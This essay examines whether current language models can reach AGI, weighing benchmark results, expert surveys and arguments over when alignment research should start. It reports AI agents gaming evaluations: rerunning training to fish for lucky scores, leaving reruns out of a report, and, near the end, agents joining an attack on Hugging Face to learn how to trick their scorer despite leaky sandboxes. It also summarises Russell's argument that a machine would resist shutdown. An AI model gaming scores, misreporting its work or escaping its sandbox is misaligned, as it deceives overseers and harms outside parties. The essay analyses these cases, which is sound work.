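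Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that one set of reruns was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned its reruns in passing in its final report, and Sol left its own out.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper also fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the human method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild the method but stopped after several bad experiments. Having the right idea was evidently not enough, so it is harder to attribute the failure to a lack of creative leaps alone.

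The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because Epoch chose a human method that had worked and left out researchers who spent similar resources and found nothing. A better baseline would be a typical group of researchers with the same budget and starting code. The study also covers only one invention. It is good evidence that agents could not reliably replace AI researchers in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about how they compare with an average researcher.

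### A small organisation's daily work

Epoch AI also tested models on its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to human work, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

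Some of the mistakes were elementary. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that an earlier version of Astra had produced ten advances on long-standing open problems in mathematics that summer, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total.

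*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the next round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of ability. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

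The verdict "none on any task" is harsh partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The average score does not have quite the same problem, though dropping easy tasks lowers it.

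AI models that cannot complete a research project can still speed up the people who run one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, into how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's range is wide, but even the lower end suggests that the models contribute something of value to research. If current architectures do have a limit, models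 built on them may still help researchers find a replacement.

### Jagged ability and answers that a program can check

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes this unevenness in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. In people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar ones, so someone who can prove a theorem can be trusted with arithmetic. AI systems, however, can solve one problem and fail at another that looks much the same to a person. In one of Mitchell's examples, adding an irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem causes a model to answer it incorrectly.

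Like Sutton, Mitchell blames the way LLMs learn, and adds that people have bodies and care what happens. She concludes that any internal models of the world LLMs have are unlike ours. She also warns that benchmarks hide the problem, because they count correct answers without showing whether a system reached them by a sound method. In one study, a network classifying photographs of skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, because doctors had tended to measure the malignant lesions.

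This account explains why AI might be good at different tasks than humans are, but it does not predict which ones, because every LLM lacks a body and a stake in the outcome, whether it is working on the zeta function or planning a pilot experiment. Marcus suggested a more specific hypothesis for GPT-6 Astra, that models do best where a computer can check the answer. Such checks supply scores for reinforcement learning, and they also let a trained system make many attempts and discard the failures.

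AI systems have broadly done better where software can check their work. Mathematics has proof checkers, while people had to judge the work of Kirgis's agents and the results of Epoch's office tasks. Even within Epoch's tasks, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement.

However, several results fit less well. Only 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete proof in Lean. The journalist Carolyn Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard for a separate test called First Proof, where they graded solutions from four AI systems by hand, and that seven of the ten problems received a passing grade across the systems. Models can therefore write sound proofs even when no program checks them, though they may have learned to do so by training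 on answers that a program could check.

AI systems can still fail at problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems comes with a program to verify each solution. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and columns filled with 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer could check a candidate almost instantly. Yet AI systems had solved only 3 of the 50 problems by summer 2026, according to a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI. Training priorities seem to matter too. Programs can check answers in both mathematics and software engineering, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks while trailing Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

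InnovationEval fits the hypothesis least well. The agents made almost no progress, even though they could measure for themselves whether a new training method raised the score. But each measurement used up some of their 3,000 hours, and random variation could make a useless method look good. A proof checker, by contrast, is fast and gives the same result every time. The hypothesis can be narrowed to tasks where checks are fast and exact, and the evidence seems to support this version. It covers much less of human work, since it may take years to find out whether a business plan or a new drug works.

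Where no exact check exists, developers can use a second model as the judge. That works only if the judge recognises good work, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Easy, exact checks cannot be the only route to skill, because LLMs learned to write fluent prose and hold conversations from human text and human ratings. The hypothesis is best read as explaining where reinforcement learning has pushed models far beyond the level of their training text.

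### Gaps that closed within a year

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results such as the unit distance disproof an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. A single such result is enough to refute the claim that LLMs can never do original mathematics, whatever their success rate.

Failures are harder to interpret because a gap that will soon close can look the same as one that never will. When an Epoch AI interviewer asked the mathematician Daniel Litt in early 2026 for the hardest problem that AI could solve, he suggested a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as a good baseline. He also mentioned a few open problems that AI had helped to resolve. His answer was reasonable but out of date within months. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job, and the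 models failed every task. By November, the best model met about four fifths of the standards in a similar test.

Repeated tests would give better evidence of a lasting limit than a single test. Such a limit would become more likely if scores on open-ended research stayed flat for years while models received more training and computing power and improved at other skills. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand InnovationEval, which could provide this evidence. Even after a long plateau, the cause would be uncertain, because transformers might be unable to do the work or developers might lack an efficient way to tell good research from bad during training.

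## What researchers and forecasters expect

No test can yet distinguish a lasting limit from a gap that developers will close in a year or two, so people on both sides appeal to expert opinion. Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students.

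The 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew similar interest, between 150 and 260 people answered them. Those who did may also have stronger views on AGI than their colleagues.

Press reports also changed what the respondents had said. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the result to language models, although the article kept the wider wording. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, reprinted from Nature, reported that the vast majority thought neural networks alone would not be enough. That is a stronger claim, because someone who doubts that scaling will be enough may still expect neural networks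 to succeed with a better training method.

The stronger claim may come from another AAAI question, about symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to explicitly stated facts. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic. GPT-6 Astra has since written its own symbolic rules while playing games, but it is unclear whether respondents would count that as a symbolic technique.

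Models have changed a lot since the survey. In March 2025, o3 failed nearly all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which the best models now solve, and the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture came more than a year later. Some respondents would probably answer differently now. Others could say they were right, because they had doubted only scaling, and much of the progress came from training models to reason and giving them better harnesses. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a December 2025 video discussion in which AAAI's panel returned to AGI, but a conversation among a few experts cannot show how the wider membership's views have changed.

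### Two surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

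The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

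News reports can easily drop the assumption and make the forecast sound more confident than it is. For the experts, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

and the chance by 2039 is about 20%. These figures are approximate, because they combine medians from separate questions.

The remaining 20% combines the chance that machines have a fundamental limit with the chances of a war, a worldwide ban, or a machine that can do the work but costs too much. Success could come from any design, so a panellist who thinks transformers will never achieve it could still answer 2050.

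The question also asks panellists to predict one another's opinions. OpenAI has already announced the onset of AGI without convincing its critics, so agreement that AGI exists could come years after AGI itself. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute had to revise its report on an earlier survey because of an error involving a similarly framed question.

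*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered mostly the same questions in August.

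Anthropic's staff use AI heavily and may know about models that the company has not released. They also chose to work there, and many would gain financially if AI succeeded. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagree mostly about the next few years. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

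### Why the answers differ

Most of AAAI's respondents doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI, the Institute's median expert expects AGI around 2050, and most of Anthropic's staff think AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These views are compatible. Some new idea could lead to AGI around 2050, and a system could make a major discovery in chemistry before then while still being very bad at running an office. The Institute's definition of AGI requires high performance in every non-physical occupation, so poor performance in even one would delay it.

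The largest gap is between scaling alone and the current paradigm with additions. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defined "current methods" as known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas". It is hard to say whether reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was such an idea. A researcher from 2019 would recognise every ingredient, but the combination achieved things that larger models without it had not. If AGI arrives after two or three more changes of this size, both sides will be right, because the current paradigm will have succeeded after scaling alone had failed.

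### Limits and dates that failed

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no text explains that a phone lying on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. That prediction failed within a year, when ChatGPT could answer such questions. LeCun can still make the different claim that a correct sentence about a phone does not amount to understanding physics.

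Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The title was badly wrong as a forecast that progress would stall. Marcus also complained in the essay that deep learning was unreliable and that making models larger would not make them truthful. That complaint has held up better, since some leading models still often guess when they lack a fact.

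People who predict early arrival have a poor record too. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against him in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk's forecast "mostly false". In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) points out that Musk now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, in effect postponing his old date by two years.

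Forecasts of particular skills, by contrast, have usually underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with results over 18 months. The table combines some of his examples with one from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
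| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

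Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but the test scores and revenues are public. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when leaders predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. This rule is generous to optimists, since tripling the timeline of about 20 months in Musk's 2024 forecast gives him until spring 2029.

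AI has scored higher on tests than forecast, but most forecasters correctly expected it to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. This fits the uneven record of deployed systems. It also helps explain why sceptics can lose bets about particular skills even though enthusiasts have lost bets about general intelligence.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by then, as judged by a panel, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On money alone, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between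 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave him a 17% chance.

In early September 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus judged his own bet and put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 brings AI closer to one of the tasks, learning the basics of almost any new video game. Another is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. AI now writes many proofs in this form, but the task requires being able to convert any proof in the literature, and most of the problems in OpenAI's October release came without a complete Lean proof.

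Marcus could win the bet even if AI matched ordinary people. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post objected that three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, which hardly any human can produce. If AI failed those three, it could complete at most seven tasks, and Brundage would lose. A win for Brundage would be much more informative, because AI would need nearly every kind of ability on the list, including at least one of those three.

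### How much weight to give expert opinion

The December 2024 survey in Todd's comparison is a good reason for caution about AAAI's 76%. Its respondents had published at leading AI conferences and answered only a few months before AAAI's results came out, yet their median forecast for a specific mathematical achievement was about 28 years too late. Older surveys were also too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2037 as the expected date for AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, but AI was already doing so in 2026.

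However, mathematics has exact checks that help developers train models, while much other work has no such checks. Researchers could have been far too pessimistic about AI proving theorems and still be right that scaling won't produce a competent manager. Their mistake is a reason to trust their forecasts less in general, but it does not show that AGI is close.

Evidence from tests and products also influences expert opinion. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, who generally expected AGI sooner in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and sooner again in early 2026. By August the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, had shortened their estimates slightly further, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Chollet also revised his expectations after Astra beat his test sooner than he had predicted. Changing a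 forecast when new models appear is sensible, but anyone who has already counted those models' results as evidence should not count the revised forecasts as separate evidence.

Forecast dates can help people plan, for instance when deciding how soon to start safety work, but they are weak evidence about what a transformer can learn. A forecaster might choose 2050 because of a theorem, the price of electricity, or a feeling that technology usually takes longer than its promoters claim.

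Researchers who agree that scaling will fail can disagree about why. Marcus thinks that neural networks need symbolic methods. Sutton also doubts that LLMs are the right route, but he told Nature that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is "probably a mistake". LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, Scientific American reports. All three could answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question, so a large majority for that answer gives little support to any particular account of the limit. A more useful survey would ask researchers which ability they think current systems cannot acquire, why, and what result would change their minds.

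## The argument that alignment research comes too early

Some people who doubt that current systems can reach AGI also conclude that research on controlling it should wait. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Current systems will not become generally intelligent, however far developers scale them.
2. So if anyone ever builds an AGI, it will have a design that nobody knows yet.
3. Nobody can make a machine safe without knowing its design.
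4. So research on making AGI safe should wait until somebody has a design.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises without further, unstated assumptions. One is that the time between the first design and the finished machine will be long enough for the research. Another is that systems less capable than AGI are not dangerous enough to need alignment research, which has to be assumed if the argument is used against such research in general. Most of the debate is about these two assumptions, and much less of it is about transformers.

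### Mars, turbojets and house cats

The best-known version of this argument comes from Andrew Ng, who worked on AI at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview in Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and that an evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, too far off for him to know how to work on the problem productively.

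Ng's evidence was machine translation. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng was right that the field needed new algorithms, but only two years later, researchers at Google published the transformer in a paper whose main experiments were on translation. Even LeCun now calls LLMs superhuman at translation, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. People still learn languages from far less text than machines do, as Ng said, but that difference was a poor predictor of how soon machines would improve.

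Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he also said he did not object to others forming committees on the subject but did not want to be on one. This is a much weaker claim than the argument above. A researcher can sensibly leave a problem to others because he is more useful elsewhere, but that doesn't mean nobody should work on it.

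In June 2023, LeCun said that asking people about AI safety was like asking them in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which had not yet been invented (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). In a version quoted in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he sets the comparison in 1920 and adds that without a "semi credible design" people are "discussing the sex of angels", a French expression for a pointless debate.

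In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI, wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that they first needed at least "a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat. In the same post, he moved the aircraft comparison to 1925. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* explains that he likes the cat example because cats have a mental model of the world.

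The history of jets partly supports him. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and the first jet airliner, the Comet, began carrying paying passengers in 1952, 22 years after Whittle's application. But two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue. Engineers had been studying metal fatigue for a century, since the axles of early railway carriages began to snap. So some of the knowledge that makes a machine safe can be older than the machine's design, which counts against premise 3.

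LeCun expects mistakes with AI to hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but not to wipe out humanity. The real disagreement is over whether AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale, and the comparison with aircraft can't resolve it. Learning from crashes works if people can ground the fleet afterwards, but those who worry about AGI fear a first failure that nobody could reverse.

Aviation is also a favourable example, because we already know it turned out well. In 1925, the year in LeCun's post, the US Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol, where some physicians warned that it would poison the public. Sales went ahead, and although safety did eventually improve, the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars did so only in 2021.

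#### Safety work without a design

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks one central problem is already clear. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he argues that people cannot completely and correctly state what they want, so a very capable machine that pursues a fixed objective will cause harm its designers did not foresee. He also argues that the machine will resist being switched off, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. LeCun thinks machines will not have such drives unless people build them in.

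The two men disagree about machines that pursue objectives, and neither's position depends on whether the machine is a transformer. Researchers can study some of these machines now, but their findings might be too general to help an engineer with a particular design. Russell's argument therefore shows only that some useful work can start early.

LeCun's own research makes premise 3 harder for him to use. He has proposed a design for a machine that plans its actions to meet objectives, and he claims it will be safe and steerable. If that design is credible, by his own test it is no longer too early to discuss its safety. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, also thinks early work can succeed. He told Fortune in January 2026 that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". But a researcher's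 confidence in his own method is weak evidence that it will work.

### The asteroid

Russell replies to Ng that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. Since companies are already spending heavily to build more capable AI, he also thinks a better comparison than Ng's would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

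The asteroid example refutes the claim that a distant danger never justifies work today. It is less useful against premise 3, because the asteroid's arrival date is known and engineers know enough about how asteroids move to start designing a way to deflect one. TIME's *Stuart Russell* describes another example from Russell's book that avoids these weaknesses. Aliens email humanity to say that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. The arrival date and the nature of the aliens are both uncertain, but doing nothing still seems foolish.

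A more serious difference is that AGI, unlike asteroids and aliens, will arrive only if people build it. They could in principle delay building it until the safety work is done. LeCun relied on a similar argument in 2023 when he said that people "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested. It is doubtful that companies would wait, because each has reason to fear that a competitor will not.

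### A new design could come soon

Premise 1 is about current systems, so at most it shows that AGI will not come from them. A better design might appear next year, and LeCun is trying to build one at his company, AMI Labs. He is sceptical about LLMs and, for a different reason, about early dates for superintelligence. When asked at a summit in India whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he answered "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). He apparently meant his lifetime. Someone who agrees with him about LLMs still needs separate evidence that superintelligence will not arrive soon.

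*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) gives an example from physics of how quickly such a judgement can go wrong. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, but less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

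This example is hand-picked, and fusion power has remained decades away for most of a century. The example also lends some support to waiting for a design, because the first reactor did not run until December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea, and its builders had time to add control rods.

AI might allow less time. ChatGPT came out five years after the paper that introduced transformers, and developers now have far more computing power, money and trained staff to put behind a promising idea. If the next design took five years to become an AGI and the safety work took ten, people who waited for the design before starting would finish five years late. LeCun expects a longer interval. He wrote in 2024 that machines would need years to become as smart as cats and more years to become as smart as people. Those stages would give some warning if people could recognise them. But AI went from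 failing at ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether machines can learn unfamiliar games, to mastering it within six months, partly because of a better harness. Anyone who had planned to start safety work when machines reached that stage would have had little notice.

### What waiting costs

A simple calculation shows how much difference an early start could make. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, about 2.8%. The median arrival date is then 24 years off, in 2050, which matches the conditional forecast of the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. If the safety work will be ready in *t* years, the chance that AGI comes first is

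1 − 2^(−t/24).

The table assumes the work takes ten years for anyone who starts today. It also gives results for a much earlier and a much later median.

| Plan | Years until ready | Chance of being late, median 10 years off | Median 24 years off | Median 300 years off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 10 | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |
| Wait ten years | 20 | 75% | 44% | 4.5% |
| Wait ten years, after which the work takes half as long | 15 | 65% | 35% | 3.4% |

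With a median of 24 years, waiting raises the chance of being late from 25% to 44%. Even if what researchers learn in the meantime cuts the work to five years, the chance is still 35%. This example doesn't assume that AGI is close. Russell thought in 2016 that superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and he still wanted the work to begin.

The last column is closer to what Ng expected in 2015. If the median is 300 years away, starting now lowers the chance of being late by only about two percentage points. That might still be worth paying for if being late meant extinction, but the money could easily do more good elsewhere. Ng's conclusion was therefore reasonable given his dates, but he was too confident in them.

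#### When waiting is better

Waiting makes the work ready sooner only if it saves more time than it uses up. A ten-year wait can never do that for a ten-year project, but a shorter wait can. If a two-year wait cut the work from ten years to five, the work would be ready in seven, and the chance of being late would fall to 18%. This could happen if a new design were about to appear or AI systems were about to take over much of the research. But those AI systems would probably also help people build AGI sooner, which would use up some of the time saved.

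People who start now could also switch to the new design or tools as soon as they appear. They would then finish no later than those who had waited, unless their early work had misled them. So the main advantage of waiting is usually avoiding the cost of useless research.

Suppose there is only a one in five chance that research done now will apply to the eventual design. If it doesn't apply, researchers have to begin again in ten years. The chance of being late is then

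0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 44% ≈ 40%,

compared with 44% for waiting. An early start therefore buys a reduction of about four percentage points. It is worthwhile if it costs less than about 4% of the loss that being late would cause. If being late would mean a catastrophe, this condition is easy to meet. If it would mean a few years of faulty products, it may not be, especially since money saved now could pay for researchers later who know what they are working on.

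Early research could also do harm by making AI systems more useful and so bringing AGI closer. In this model, successful early work would have to cut the median time to AGI from 24 years to 12 before starting now became as risky as waiting ten years. A much smaller acceleration would be enough if the research had only a one in five chance of applying.

The model may overstate the risk of waiting, because the first AGI might be safe through luck or ordinary engineering even if alignment research is late, and developers might hold AGI back until the research is done. It also assumes that research can start at full speed on any date, which understates the risk, because a field has to train its researchers first and a doctorate alone takes about five years. The percentages depend on invented inputs and are not a forecast, but they show that "AGI is probably decades away" is not by itself a reason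 to wait.

### The objection from present harms

A different objection is that AI is already hurting people, and talk of AGI draws attention and money away from them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors argued this in March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They wrote that the letter focused on imagined future risks and left out existing ones, such as worker exploitation, data taken without permission, large volumes of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also objected that describing AI as a powerful mind hides the responsibility of the people who build and deploy it.

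Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a related view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt inventions much more slowly than researchers produce them. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of AI's risks. They also doubt that training a model to behave well can prevent misuse, since a model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud. They would rather make society more resilient to failures and borrow methods from computer security and other fields, such as giving each system only the access it needs.

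If a researcher's time or a dollar can go to only one thing, alignment research takes resources from other work. This objection would apply even if AGI were fairly close. Ng also made a version of it, saying in both interviews that he was more concerned about machines displacing workers.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether reading about the existential risks of AI distracts people from its present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in 2025, the reading made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence about what people think after reading an article, but weaker evidence about how foundations divide their grants or how legislators spend their time, where the objection is strongest.

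Another reply is that the two kinds of research overlap. Russell gives the example of social media algorithms, which he thinks learned to manipulate users because their objective was to get clicks. Other researchers dispute how much political damage this did, but the example shows how a badly chosen objective can cause trouble even in a simple system. Work on getting a machine to do what its users intend could therefore help with both present and future harms. But the overlap is only partial, since better objectives would not help underpaid data workers, and some theoretical work on superintelligence has no use today.

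Narayanan and Kapoor are right that slow adoption gives society time to adapt to many effects of AI. But a capable system can do damage while its developer is still testing it, long before most organisations adopt it.

### Danger without general intelligence

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation of the agents' behaviour at OpenAI by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a colleague from Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive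 people.

The incident did not require general intelligence under a demanding definition. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-3 that month with the standard harness, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the rest. Both models were persistent and good at computing, and that was enough for the incident to happen.

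In Fortune's 1 October article, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) applies the words "zero concerns" to the recent incidents, rather than to extinction as the headline does, and writes that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reads the interview the same way. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and system design. He said the agents should have been in sandboxes, closed environments from which a program cannot reach other computers, but that these were "leaky and horribly designed".

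He may well be right about the sandboxes. The investigation cannot confirm or refute this, because its agreement with OpenAI put the effectiveness of the safeguards outside its scope. But his explanation weakens his earlier reassurance. In 2023 he trusted people to test powerful systems in sandboxes before releasing them, and three years later one of the leading companies could not secure its sandboxes. However, OpenAI was still testing these agents, and nobody had given them anything close to unlimited power.

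LeCun also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he means that they were trying to get a high score, this fits their stated motives. But OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company, and Russell warned about machines that pursue their objectives by means nobody intended. Better sandboxes would have stopped the attack without changing the agents' readiness to cheat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced such behaviour. If they had, training and bad sandboxes could both have contributed to the attack.

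One of the investigators goes further in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and calls the incident a major warning shot, possibly the last. The attack shows that agents can cooperate on something harmful that their developer did not want. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, since these agents were trying to get better test scores and people regained control.

In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called AI takeover science fiction. He said that AI will advance gradually in different fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule over people. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, iNews24 reports. He was less confident in 2023, when he described LLMs as neither reliably steerable nor controllable. He thought these faults mattered little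 in the long run because LLMs were "also not the future", and he predicted that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years. Developers have not done so, and companies now give LLM-based agents access to code, credentials and other computers. People therefore need ways to make those agents safe whether or not AGI ever comes from the same design.

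## The argument that alignment research studies the wrong systems

Making today's agents safe is useful in itself, but many alignment researchers study LLMs because they expect the results to help with AGI as well. Some critics doubt this because they think an AGI would plan and pursue goals in ways that LLMs do not. Others expect AGI to have a particular new design that needs its own safety methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think current methods may be enough to produce AGI but are a poor way to make it safe.

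### Whether LLMs plan

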